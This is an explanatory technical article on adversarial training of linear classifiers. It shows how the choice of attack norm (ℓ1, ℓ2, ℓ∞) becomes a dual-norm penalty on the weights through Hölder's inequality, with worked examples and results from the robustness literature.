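# How the attack norm in adversarial training determines the penalty on a classifier's weights

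## What are adversarial training, attack norms and dual norms?

Adversarial training is a way of fitting a machine-learning model so that small, deliberate changes to its inputs do not change its predictions. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters to give a low average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training adjusts them to give a low loss on examples that an imaginary attacker has altered within a fixed limit. The limit is a maximum size for the change to each example, measured by a norm, which is a function that gives the size of a vector. Researchers usually choose the norm to describe the attacks they are worried about, but for a linear classifier the choice also determines a penalty on the model's weights.

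Interest in the method grew out of the discovery that image classifiers fail on inputs that look unchanged to people. Simple models fail too. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from handwritten 7s. It got 1.6% of the images wrong. When they shifted every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction moved the model's output toward the wrong digit, it got 99% wrong.

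### Linear classifiers, margins and losses

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results. For an input $x$ with $d$ features, a weight vector $w$ and an intercept $b$, the score is $w\cdot x + b$, and its sign is the predicted label, $+1$ or $-1$. Most of what follows does not depend on the intercept, so the formulas leave it out.

The margin of example $i$, with true label $y_i$, is

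$$m_i = y_i\, w\cdot x_i .$$

The margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. For example, if $w = (3, -4)$ and the input $x = (2, 0.5)$ has label $+1$, the score is $6 - 2 = 4$, so the margin is 4. With label $-1$, the margin would be $-4$. Doubling both weights doubles the margin without changing any prediction, so a margin of 4 means little unless we know how large the weights are. For this reason, some authors use the word differently. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) uses "margin" to mean the smallest $m_i$ in the dataset divided by a norm of the weights, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example.

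Training needs a loss, a number that is high for bad margins and low for good ones. Two common choices are

$$\text{hinge: } \max(0,\, 1-m), \qquad \text{logistic: } \log(1+e^{-m}).$$

At a margin of 0, the hinge loss is 1 and the logistic loss is about 0.69. The hinge loss falls to 0 at a margin of 1 and stays there, while the logistic loss is still about 0.02 at a margin of 4 and keeps shrinking without ever reaching 0. Theoretical papers often also use the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, because it behaves like the logistic loss at large margins and is easier to handle in proofs. None of the three losses ever rises as the margin grows, a property on which Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) build their analysis in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*. The attacker can therefore make the loss as high as possible by making the margin as low as possible.

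### The min-max objective

Adversarial training of a linear classifier solves

$$\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_q \le \varepsilon}\; \ell\big(y_i\, w\cdot(x_i+\delta_i)\big).$$

Here $\ell$ without a subscript is the loss, $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the attack norm, and $\varepsilon$ is the radius, the largest perturbation the attacker may make. For fixed weights, the maximum finds the perturbation $\delta_i$ that gives the highest loss on example $i$. The sum averages these losses over the $n$ examples, and the minimum picks the weights that make the average lowest. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this formulation standard for neural networks in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which describes the inner maximisation as the attack and the outer minimisation as the training. They took the formulation from robust optimisation, a field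 they trace back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

Each example gets its own $\delta_i$. An attacker who had to apply one perturbation to the whole dataset would be much weaker, because a change that lowers the score hurts the classifier on examples labelled $+1$ but helps it on those labelled $-1$. Seeing the weights before choosing the perturbations also makes the attacker stronger. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, describe the result as a kind of smoothing, in which the learner tries to fit the label $y_i$ to every point within $\varepsilon$ of $x_i$.

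Adding random noise to the training data takes less computation than adversarial training, but it gave little protection when Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a small neural network for handwritten digits. The network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples after ordinary training and 86.2% after training on images with a random $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ added to each pixel. Adversarial training, together with a larger network and a different stopping rule, reduced the figure to 17.9%. Random changes mostly cancel out in the score, while the attacker's changes all push it the same way.

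The radius $\varepsilon$ determines how much the attack affects training. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the objective is the same as in ordinary training. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* that a large enough radius lets the attacker turn any input into any other, so the classifier's best strategy is to ignore the input and always predict the more common label.

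Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for neural networks at scale, so practitioners approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent. This method repeatedly changes the input by a small step that raises the loss, then moves it back into the allowed region if it has left. For a linear classifier, the maximum can be computed exactly by subtracting $\varepsilon$ times a norm of the weights from the margin and evaluating the loss at the result.

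### What each attack norm allows

For $q \ge 1$, the $\ell_q$ norm of a vector $v$ is $\|v\|_q = \big(\sum_j |v_j|^q\big)^{1/q}$. Three cases cover nearly all the literature:

$$\|v\|_1 = \sum_j |v_j|, \qquad \|v\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j v_j^2}, \qquad \|v\|_\infty = \max_j |v_j| .$$

The set of perturbations with norm at most $\varepsilon$ is called a ball, whatever its shape. With two features, the $\ell_1$ ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes, the $\ell_2$ ball is a disc, and the $\ell_\infty$ ball is a square.

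An $\ell_1$ limit caps the sum of the absolute changes to all the features at $\varepsilon$, and the attacker may use that whole amount on one feature. An $\ell_2$ limit allows the attacker to move the input up to a straight-line distance of $\varepsilon$ in any direction. An $\ell_\infty$ limit applies to each feature separately, so the attacker can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$ at the same time.

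The same radius $\varepsilon$ can therefore allow attacks of different strength under different norms. The digit images in the example above have 784 pixels, so a perturbation that shifts every pixel by 0.25 has an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.25, an $\ell_2$ norm of 7 and an $\ell_1$ norm of 196. The ratio between two norms depends on the number of features and on the direction of the perturbation.

Goodfellow and colleagues motivate the $\ell_\infty$ norm by the precision of the data. An image with 8 bits per pixel discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the full range, so a classifier should not react if every pixel changes by less than that. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, say that $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ are the typical choices today and that $\ell_\infty$ is the most common in practice. Neither norm models what people notice very well. Zhao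 (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, acknowledges this limitation but defends both as explicit mathematical threat models.

Against a linear classifier, it is always optimal for an $\ell_1$ attacker to change only the feature with the largest absolute weight, because that changes the classifier's output most per unit of perturbation. A neural network's sensitivity to each feature changes as the input moves, so the best $\ell_1$ attack may spread across several features. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, attacked image classifiers under norms from $\ell_1$ to $\ell_2$ and found the best compromise between sparse and smooth perturbations at exponents of 1.3 to 1.5.

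### Dual norms and Hölder's inequality

A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score of a linear classifier by $w\cdot\delta$. How large can that change be if $\delta$ has limited size? The dual norm is the answer for a size limit of 1:

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|v\|\le 1} w\cdot v .$$

It measures the weights in terms of the damage that a particular attacker can do with them. When the attack norm is $\ell_q$, the dual norm is $\ell_p$, where

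$$\frac1p + \frac1q = 1,$$

with $1/\infty$ counting as 0. So $\ell_\infty$ goes with $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ goes with itself, and $\ell_1$ goes with $\ell_\infty$. In between, $\ell_4$ goes with $\ell_{4/3}$. The relation runs both ways: taking the dual twice gives back the original norm.

The fact behind these pairs is Hölder's inequality, which holds for all vectors $w$ and $v$:

$$|w\cdot v| \le \|w\|_p\, \|v\|_q .$$

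For the pair $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$, Hölder's inequality holds because each term $w_j v_j$ in the sum $w\cdot v$ is at most $|w_j|$ times the largest entry of $v$ in absolute value, so the sum is at most $\|w\|_1\|v\|_\infty$. For $\ell_2$ paired with itself, the inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. For every $w$, some $v$ reaches the bound exactly, so an attacker can do all the damage the bound allows. El Ghaoui's *Hyper-Textbook* gives this $v$ for the $\ell_\infty$ case as the vector of signs of $w$. The best perturbations of size 1 against the weights $(3, -4)$ are easy to check by hand.

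| Attack norm | Dual norm | Perturbation that raises the score most | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | $(1, -1)$ | $3 + 4 = 7$ |
| $\ell_2$ | $\ell_2$ | $(0.6, -0.8)$ | $1.8 + 3.2 = 5$ |
| $\ell_1$ | $\ell_\infty$ | $(0, -1)$ | $4$ |

The attacker flips the signs to lower the score. With radius $\varepsilon$ in place of 1, the largest change is $\varepsilon\|w\|_p$. At a radius of 0.6, the $\ell_\infty$ attacker can shift the score by 4.2, which is enough to change the classification of the earlier example, whose margin is 4. The other two attackers cannot shift the score far enough to do this.

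The gap between 7 and 4 is modest with two features, but it grows quickly as features are added. This growth was the core of Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation for adversarial examples. If 784 weights have an average absolute value of 0.1, their $\ell_1$ norm is 78.4, and an attacker who moves each pixel by 0.01 can shift the score by 0.784. Adding more pixels with weights of similar size increases the shift, even though each pixel still moves by only 0.01.

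### Ridge, lasso and outside penalties

Statisticians were penalising weight norms long before anyone worried about attackers, mainly to stop models from fitting noise. They add the penalty to the total loss:

$$\text{ridge: } \frac1n\sum_i \ell(m_i) + \lambda\|w\|_2^2, \qquad \text{lasso: } \frac1n\sum_i \ell(m_i) + \lambda\|w\|_1 ,$$

where $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the strength. Both began as methods for linear regression, with squared error as the loss, but the penalties work with classification losses too. Neural network practitioners know the ridge penalty as weight decay. These are outside penalties: the cost depends on $w$ alone, whatever the margins happen to be.

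Ridge shrinks weights, while lasso also sets some of them to exactly zero. Ridge adds the penalty $\lambda w^2$ for each weight $w$, and lasso adds $\lambda|w|$. Suppose the data alone would set a single weight to $a$, and moving it to $w$ raises the loss by $\tfrac12(w-a)^2$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, ridge halves the weight, so 2 becomes 1 and 0.3 becomes 0.15. Lasso moves the weight toward zero by 0.5, stopping if it reaches zero, so 2 becomes 1.5 and 0.3 becomes 0. The results differ because the slope of $\lambda w^2$ approaches zero as the weight does, so shrinking an already small weight barely reduces the ridge penalty. The lasso penalty rises at the rate $\lambda$ as a weight moves away from zero, so the weight stays at zero unless moving it reduces the loss faster than that.

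Geometrically, limiting $\|w\|_1$ confines the weights to a diamond. The best point in a diamond often sits at a corner, where one or more weights are zero, but depending on the data, it can also lie along an edge (UBC's *LASSO Regression* lecture).

Adversarial training can be combined with a separate penalty on the weights. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) study this combination in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, adding a term $\lambda\|w\|_r^r$ to the min-max objective. The exponent $r$ can be chosen independently of the attack norm. For example, one can train against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and add a ridge penalty ($r = 2$).

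### Separable data and the two accuracies

A dataset is linearly separable if some linear classifier gets every example right, so that all the margins are positive. This is common when there are more features than examples. Scaling up the weights of such a classifier increases every margin and drives the logistic or exponential loss towards zero, so no finite weight vector minimizes the loss. The weights can keep growing for as long as training continues, and the direction in which they grow is what matters.

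Robustly separable data meet the stricter condition that some linear classifier still gets every example right after every allowed perturbation. This depends on the norm and the radius as well as the data. Feng and Paudice use a dataset of two points, $(1/2, 1/4)$ and $(1/2, 1/2)$, both labelled $+1$, and a classifier without an intercept. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a radius below 1/2, the weights $(1, 0)$ work because the first coordinate stays positive. At a radius of 1/2, the attacker can move the first point to the origin, where all weights give a margin of zero.

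A classifier's standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under the worst allowed perturbation of each input. The allowed perturbations include leaving the input unchanged, so robust accuracy can never be higher than standard accuracy. Vilucchio and colleagues call the gap between them the boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly when they are unaltered but incorrectly under the worst allowed perturbation. In the example of the 3s and 7s, standard accuracy was 98.4% and robust accuracy was 1%.

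That 1% is exact for the images tested, because the worst perturbation of a linear classifier is known. For neural networks, the reported robust accuracy is usually an upper limit, since a stronger attack might succeed where the tested ones failed. Mądry and colleagues reported robust accuracies of 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, against the strongest attacks they tried.

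### A warning about letters

Notation varies between papers. From here on, $\ell_q$ is the attack norm, $\ell_p$ is its dual, which measures the weights, and $\ell_r$ is the norm of any explicit regulariser the practitioner adds.

| Work | Attack norm | Dual norm | Radius | Norm of a separate limit or penalty on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | $\ell_q$ | $\ell_p$ | $c$ | none |
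| Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi | $\ell_p$ | $\ell_q$ | $\varepsilon$ | none |
| Zhao | $\ell_p$ | $\ell_q$ | $\varepsilon$ | none |
| Vilucchio and colleagues | $\ell_p$ | $\ell_{p^*}$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\ell_r$ |
| Awasthi and colleagues | $\ell_r$ | $\ell_{r^*}$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\ell_p$ |

The last two rows are the easiest to mix up because they swap the values of $r$ and $p$. The term "$\ell_1$ robustness" can also mislead, because it normally refers to robustness against attacks of limited $\ell_1$ size, for which the relevant norm of the weights is $\ell_\infty$.

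## How does the worst perturbation become a penalty on the weights?

When the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to an input $x$ with label $y$, the margin of a linear classifier changes from $m$ to

$$y\,w\cdot(x+\delta) = m + y\,w\cdot\delta .$$

The added term does not contain $x$, so the attacker can work out the most harmful perturbation from the weights and the label alone. This perturbation reduces the margin of every training example by the same amount, which is the penalty on the weights.

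### From the largest loss to the smallest margin

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi give the derivation in a few lines for the logistic, exponential and hinge losses. Since these losses never rise with the margin, the largest loss comes at the smallest margin:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_q\le\varepsilon} \ell(m + y\,w\cdot\delta) \;=\; \ell\Big(m + \min_{\|\delta\|_q\le\varepsilon} y\,w\cdot\delta\Big).$$

The attacker now only has to minimise a linear function over a ball, and the shape of the loss no longer matters. Hölder's inequality limits how low that function can go. Since $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$,

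$$y\,w\cdot\delta \;\ge\; -|w\cdot\delta| \;\ge\; -\|w\|_p\,\|\delta\|_q \;\ge\; -\varepsilon\|w\|_p .$$

On its own, this shows only that the loss cannot exceed $\ell(m-\varepsilon\|w\|_p)$. The result is exact because, for any weights, some allowed perturbation turns all three inequalities into equalities. So the worst-case loss on the example is $\ell(m-\varepsilon\|w\|_p)$, and adversarial training of a linear classifier is the same problem as

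$$\min_w\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(m_i-\varepsilon\|w\|_p\big).$$

The attacker no longer appears in the objective, so adversarial training becomes ordinary training on the robust margins $m_i-\varepsilon\|w\|_p$. An intercept $b$ would change $m_i$ but not the penalty, because the attacker can alter only the inputs.

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the $\ell_\infty$ case for logistic regression in 2014. Their printed formula mistakenly multiplies the penalty by the label, which is right for examples labelled $+1$ but rewards large weights on examples labelled $-1$. Feng and Paudice use the correct version, in which the loss on example $i$ is $\log(1+e^{-m_i+\varepsilon\|w\|_1})$. The argument also works for the last layer of a neural network, which is often a linear classifier of its own inputs. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) applies the argument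 to that layer.

### What the attacker does to each feature

When $p$ is finite and greater than 1, the worst perturbation changes feature $j$ by

$$\delta_j = -\,y\,\varepsilon\,\frac{\operatorname{sign}(w_j)\,|w_j|^{p-1}}{\|w\|_p^{\,p-1}} .$$

The perturbation's total effect is $\sum_j y\,w_j\delta_j = -\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|^p/\|w\|_p^{p-1} = -\varepsilon\|w\|_p$. Because $(p-1)q = p$, we have $\sum_j|\delta_j|^q = \varepsilon^q$, so the perturbation's $\ell_q$ norm is exactly $\varepsilon$, the largest allowed.

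The exponent $p-1$ determines how the attacker spreads the change over the features. Under an $\ell_2$ attack ($p=2$), each feature changes in proportion to its weight. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, $p$ falls to 1 and the exponent to 0, so every feature with a nonzero weight changes by the full $\varepsilon$:

$$\delta_j = -\,y\,\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(w_j).$$

For an $\ell_1$ attack, $p$ grows without limit, so the attacker changes only the feature $k$ with the largest $|w_k|$, by $-y\,\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(w_k)$. If several features tie for the largest $|w_k|$, any split of $\varepsilon$ among them does the same damage. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, divide it equally, which matches the limit of the general formula.

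If a weight is exactly zero, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker's perturbation of the corresponding feature doesn't affect the margin. The choice of perturbation still matters for training, because the gradient for that weight depends on the perturbed value of the feature. Feng and Paudice leave the feature unchanged, which matches how the machine-learning library PyTorch differentiates $\|w\|_1$ at a zero weight.

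### A worked example

A classifier with weights $w = (3,-4)$ gives the input $x = (1, 0.5)$, with label $+1$, a margin of $3-2 = 1$. With a radius of 0.1, the formulas give the following results.

| Attack norm | Dual norm of $w$ | Worst perturbation | Perturbed input | Robust margin | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | – | $(0,\ 0)$ | $(1,\ 0.5)$ | 1 | 0.313 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 7 | $(-0.1,\ 0.1)$ | $(0.9,\ 0.6)$ | 0.3 | 0.554 |
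| $\ell_2$ | 5 | $(-0.06,\ 0.08)$ | $(0.94,\ 0.58)$ | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| $\ell_1$ | 4 | $(0,\ 0.1)$ | $(1,\ 0.6)$ | 0.6 | 0.437 |

Each robust margin is the score of the perturbed input. For example, the robust margin under the $\ell_\infty$ attack is $3\times0.9 - 4\times0.6 = 0.3$. An $\ell_4$ attack falls between the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. Its dual norm is $\ell_{4/3}$, and the $\ell_{4/3}$ norm of these weights is about 5.91. The worst perturbation is about $(-0.080, 0.088)$, which gives a robust margin of 0.41.

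The $\ell_\infty$ attack reduces the margin by 0.7 but raises the loss by only 0.241. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) proves upper and lower bounds on the average increase in the logistic loss over the data. The increase is at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_p$, because the loss never falls by more than 1 per unit of margin. It is at least $\frac{1}{2}\varepsilon\|w\|_p$ times the share of examples that the classifier already gets wrong, because the loss falls by more than $\frac{1}{2}$ per unit of margin wherever the margin is negative.

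To change the prediction, the attacker needs a radius of at least $\varepsilon = m/\|w\|_p$, where the robust margin reaches zero. Zhao describes this radius as a normalised margin. In the example it is about 0.143 for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, 0.2 for $\ell_2$ and 0.25 for $\ell_1$. Doubling the weights doubles both the margin and the norm, so these radii don't change.

### The attack on the 3s and 7s

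The same calculation explains why Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression misclassified 99% of handwritten 3s and 7s from the MNIST dataset under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 0.25. The model misclassifies an attacked image when the image's margin before the attack is below $0.25\|w\|_1$, so 99% of the test images must have had margins below that value.

The attack used only two perturbations for the whole test set. One is the signs of the weights multiplied by 0.25, and the other is its negative. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that a person would not readily connect this pattern with the difference between a 3 and a 7. They generated it with their fast gradient sign method, which moves each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. The method finds the worst perturbation exactly for logistic regression and approximately for neural networks.

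### Limits on the attacker that a norm leaves out

The formula assumes that the attacker may use every point in the ball. This fails for images, since a pixel already at its maximum cannot get brighter. If the attacker has to stay within the valid range, some pixels cannot move by the full $\varepsilon$, so the damage differs from image to image and $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ is only an upper bound on it.

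For $\ell_1$ attacks, the valid range can rule out the single-feature solution. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses $\ell_1$ radii of 2 and 4 on CIFAR-10 and of 10 and 20 on ImageNet. If colour values run from 0 to 1, no single value can change by 2. The best attack on a linear classifier would then push the feature with the largest absolute weight to the end of its range, then the feature with the next largest, and so on until the total change reaches the radius.

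Suggala and colleagues object to a different assumption, that the label stays the same throughout the ball. If a perturbation turns a 3 into what people would call a 7, the classifier should change its answer. They propose counting only perturbations that don't change the label assigned by a reference classifier, such as a human. The allowed perturbations might then fill only part of the ball, and the dual norm would again give an upper limit on the damage.

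### Other convex losses, and regression

The derivation so far needs a loss that never rises with the margin. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove a more general theorem for any convex loss $\mathcal L$ of the score (they also require lower semicontinuity, which every convex function with finite values on the whole real line has):

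$$\max_{\|\delta\|_q\le\varepsilon} \mathcal L\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)\big) = \max_{s\in\{-1,\,1\}} \mathcal L\big(w\cdot x + s\,\varepsilon\|w\|_p\big).$$

The theorem holds because the attacker can move the score to any value between $w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_p$ and $w\cdot x+\varepsilon\|w\|_p$, and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the two ends. In classification, the loss is largest at the end with $s=-y$, which recovers the robust margin. The theorem also holds in infinite-dimensional spaces, provided the score is a continuous linear function of the input.

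In regression, $y$ is a number to predict, and the loss grows with the absolute residual $|y-w\cdot x|$. The bad end is the one farther from $y$, so the worst-case squared error is

$$\big(|y-w\cdot x|+\varepsilon\|w\|_p\big)^2 .$$

Suppose the weights $(3,-4)$ predict 1 for the input $(1, 0.5)$ and the true value is 1.5. The squared error is 0.25. At a radius of 0.1, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker lowers the prediction to 0.3, which raises the squared error to $1.2^2 = 1.44$. An $\ell_2$ attacker raises it to 1, and an $\ell_1$ attacker raises it to 0.81. If the prediction had been too high, the attackers would have increased it instead. A regression attacker therefore needs to know the input as well as the weights and the true value.

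Expanding the square gives the ordinary squared error, plus $\varepsilon^2\|w\|_p^2$, plus a cross term $2\varepsilon\|w\|_p|y-w\cdot x|$. The cross term never exceeds the sum of the other two. Ribeiro and Schön use this to show that the worst-case error is between one and two times that sum. For $\ell_2$ attacks, the sum looks like a ridge objective.

### Solving the problem without an attacker

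Removing the inner maximisation also makes the problem easier to solve. A norm is convex, so the robust margin is a concave function of the weights. Applying a convex, non-increasing loss to that margin gives a convex function, so any local minimum is a global minimum, which is rarely true of neural networks.

$\|w\|_1$ has a kink wherever a weight crosses zero, and kinks slow gradient descent. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) replaces the penalty with a new variable $t$, which must be at least $\varepsilon\|w\|_p$. The objective is then smooth, and projected gradient descent can enforce the constraint. After $k$ steps of gradient descent on fast-gradient-sign examples, the upper bound on the gap between the loss and its minimum shrinks like $1/\sqrt k$. Using $t$ improves this rate to $1/k$, and adding momentum improves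 it to $1/k^2$.

They also built a solver for regression, based on repeated ridge regressions. On a problem using the genomes of 504 lines of wheat, it finished in under five minutes, while a general-purpose convex solver had not finished after a day.

### Why equal radii are not equal threats

In the worked example, all three attackers had a radius of 0.1, and the $\ell_\infty$ attacker did the most damage. This holds for any weights, because at equal radii the $\ell_1$ ball lies inside the $\ell_2$ ball, which lies inside the $\ell_\infty$ ball. For a vector $v$ with $d$ entries,

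$$\|v\|_\infty \le \|v\|_2 \le \sqrt d\,\|v\|_\infty, \qquad \|v\|_2 \le \|v\|_1 \le \sqrt d\,\|v\|_2 .$$

An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation that moves each of $d$ features by $\varepsilon$ has an $\ell_2$ length of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. Some researchers use this length to choose comparable radii for $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) uses images with $224\times224$ pixels and three colour values per pixel, so $d$ is 150,528. An $\ell_\infty$ radius of $3/255$ allows an $\ell_2$ length of up to about 4.6, and the corresponding $\ell_2$ attack has a radius of 5.

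Theorists use the same inequalities to extend results from one norm to another. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) extends its $\ell_2$ analysis to $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks by enlarging the radius by a factor of up to $\sqrt d$. This gives a valid upper bound but can overstate the penalty. Replacing the $\ell_\infty$ ball with the smallest $\ell_2$ ball that contains it changes the penalty from $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ to $\varepsilon\sqrt d\,\|w\|_2$. The two penalties are equal if all the weights have the same absolute value, but the second is 28 times as large if only one of 784 weights is nonzero.

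*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) criticises comparisons that set the $\ell_2$ radius to $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, because the $\ell_\infty$ ball fills only a tiny part of that $\ell_2$ ball. It suggests using balls of equal volume instead, which in high dimensions means an $\ell_2$ radius of about $0.48\,\varepsilon\sqrt d$. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) uses a rougher conversion, $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/\pi}$, or about $0.56\,\varepsilon\sqrt d$. For MNIST, this turns an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1 into an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.58, roughly half the smallest distance between any two digits in the dataset. For CIFAR-10, the paper converts $2/255$ into $36/255$, which fits the formula only if $d$ is the number of pixels, 1,024. Counting all three colour values per pixel gives about $63/255$.

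Giving the two attack regions equal volumes does not make the penalties equal either. With 784 features and the factor 0.48, the penalty from the $\ell_2$ attack is about half the penalty from the $\ell_\infty$ attack if all the weights have the same absolute value, but about 14 times as large if only one weight is nonzero.

Even after the radii are rescaled, attacks under different norms produce different kinds of perturbation. *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) reports that none of the $\ell_1$ adversarial examples in its experiments lay inside the $\ell_\infty$ ball, and none of the $\ell_\infty$ examples lay inside the $\ell_1$ ball. The linear formulas predict this whenever the $\ell_1$ radius is larger than the $\ell_\infty$ radius but smaller than $d$ times that radius. The $\ell_1$ attacker then changes one feature by more than the $\ell_\infty$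 limit, while the $\ell_\infty$ attacker makes many small changes that add up to more than the $\ell_1$ limit.

The strength of an attack with a given radius also depends on the units of the data. Ribeiro and Schön point out that dividing every input by a constant and multiplying the weights by the same constant leaves all predictions unchanged, but makes an attack of fixed radius stronger by that factor. For example, a radius of 0.1 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1 is the same attack as a radius of 25.5 on pixels scaled from 0 to 255.

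For each model, dataset and norm, Duhme and colleagues choose the radius at which the attack cuts test accuracy to a third of its original value, instead of using a geometric conversion. The linear case shows why such a calibration applies only to the model it was made for. With weights $(3,-4)$, radii of 0.1 for $\ell_\infty$, 0.14 for $\ell_2$ and 0.175 for $\ell_1$ all reduce the margin by 0.7. With weights $(5,0)$, whose three dual norms are all 5, the same radii reduce it by 0.5, 0.7 and 0.875, so the $\ell_1$ attack becomes the strongest.

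## Why is the penalty inside the loss rather than added to it?

Ridge and lasso add a weight norm to the total loss, while adversarial training subtracts a weight norm from every margin before computing the loss. This is because the attacker has a separate budget for each example and can lower every margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_p$, which raises the loss a lot on some examples and hardly at all on others. An attacker with a single budget for the whole dataset would use it where it raised the loss most. With the hinge loss, the result is usually a penalty added to the total loss, equal to a fixed multiple of $\|w\|_p$ whatever the individual margins are.

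### Separate budgets and shared budgets

Separate budgets limit the size of each perturbation, while a shared budget $c$ limits the sum of the sizes:

$$\|\delta_i\|_q\le\varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{i=1}^n\|\delta_i\|_q\le c .$$

Moving example $i$ a distance $c_i$ in its worst direction lowers its margin by $c_i\|w\|_p$, so under either limit the attacker only has to choose each $c_i$. With separate budgets, the attacker sets every $c_i$ to $\varepsilon$, but with a shared budget, moving one example further leaves less for the others.

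Suppose three training examples have margins of −0.5, 0.2 and 2.0, and the dual norm of the weights is 1. Their hinge losses are 1.5, 0.8 and 0. Below a margin of 1, the hinge loss rises by as much as the margin falls. An attacker with a shared budget of 0.3 can therefore raise the total loss by 0.3 by using the budget on the first example, using it on the second, or splitting it between them. Using it on the third example would not raise the loss, because the margin would still be 1.7.

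| Attacker's budget | Loss at margin −0.5 | Loss at margin 0.2 | Loss at margin 2.0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 0.3 shared, all spent on the first example | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 0.3 for each example | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 shared, all spent on the first example | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 3.2 |

Adding an outside penalty of 0.3 per example to the clean loss also gives $2.3+3\times0.3=3.2$. The outside penalty therefore describes an attacker who can pool the three budgets of 0.3. An attacker with separate budgets has the same total of 0.9, but the 0.3 reserved for the third example doesn't increase the loss.

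### The theorem of Xu, Caramanis and Mannor

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved the general result in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*. A support vector machine is, in its basic form, a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss and an outside penalty on the weights. If the training data are not linearly separable, then for every $w$

$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|_q\le c}\ \sum_{i=1}^n \max\big(0,\,1-y_i\,w\cdot(x_i+\delta_i)\big) \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^n\max(0,\,1-m_i) \;+\; c\,\|w\|_p .$$

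The right-hand side is the objective of a support vector machine. The usual version squares the norm, but this only changes which value of $c$ gives which classifier.

The proof bounds the attacker's gain from above and below. The hinge loss never rises by more than the margin falls, so moving example $i$ by $c_i$ adds at most $c_i\|w\|_p$. The $c_i$ sum to at most $c$, so the total gain is at most $c\|w\|_p$. The attacker reaches this limit by using the whole budget on one misclassified example. Its margin is negative, so its loss rises by exactly $c\|w\|_p$.

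An attacker who may alter only one example, by up to $c$, therefore does as much damage as one who may divide $c$ among all of them. Any limit between these two gives the same penalty. Xu and colleagues list $\sum_i\sqrt{c\|\delta_i\|_q}\le c$ as one such limit.

The theorem assumes non-separable data because the attacker needs an example on which the whole budget raises the loss. For a given $w$, any example with a margin of at most 1 will do. If no linear classifier gets every example right, such an example exists for every $w$. On separable data, large enough weights can raise every margin above 1, and the attacker must then use up part of the budget before the loss starts to rise. Suppose the dataset contained only the third example, with its margin of 2.0. A budget of 0.3 would leave the loss at 0, although the penalised objective would be 0.3. A budget of 1.2 would raise the loss to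 0.2, while the penalised objective would be 1.2. Xu and colleagues note that the penalised objective is still an upper bound in such cases. These cases are common with kernel methods, which replace each input with a much longer list of features. With the popular Gaussian kernel, the training data are always separable.

Ribeiro and colleagues' general theorem for convex losses, the one behind adversarial training, gives each example its own budget and so puts the penalty inside the loss. They describe it as a generalisation of Xu and colleagues' theorem, but neither theorem is a special case of the other.

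### Which budget is realistic?

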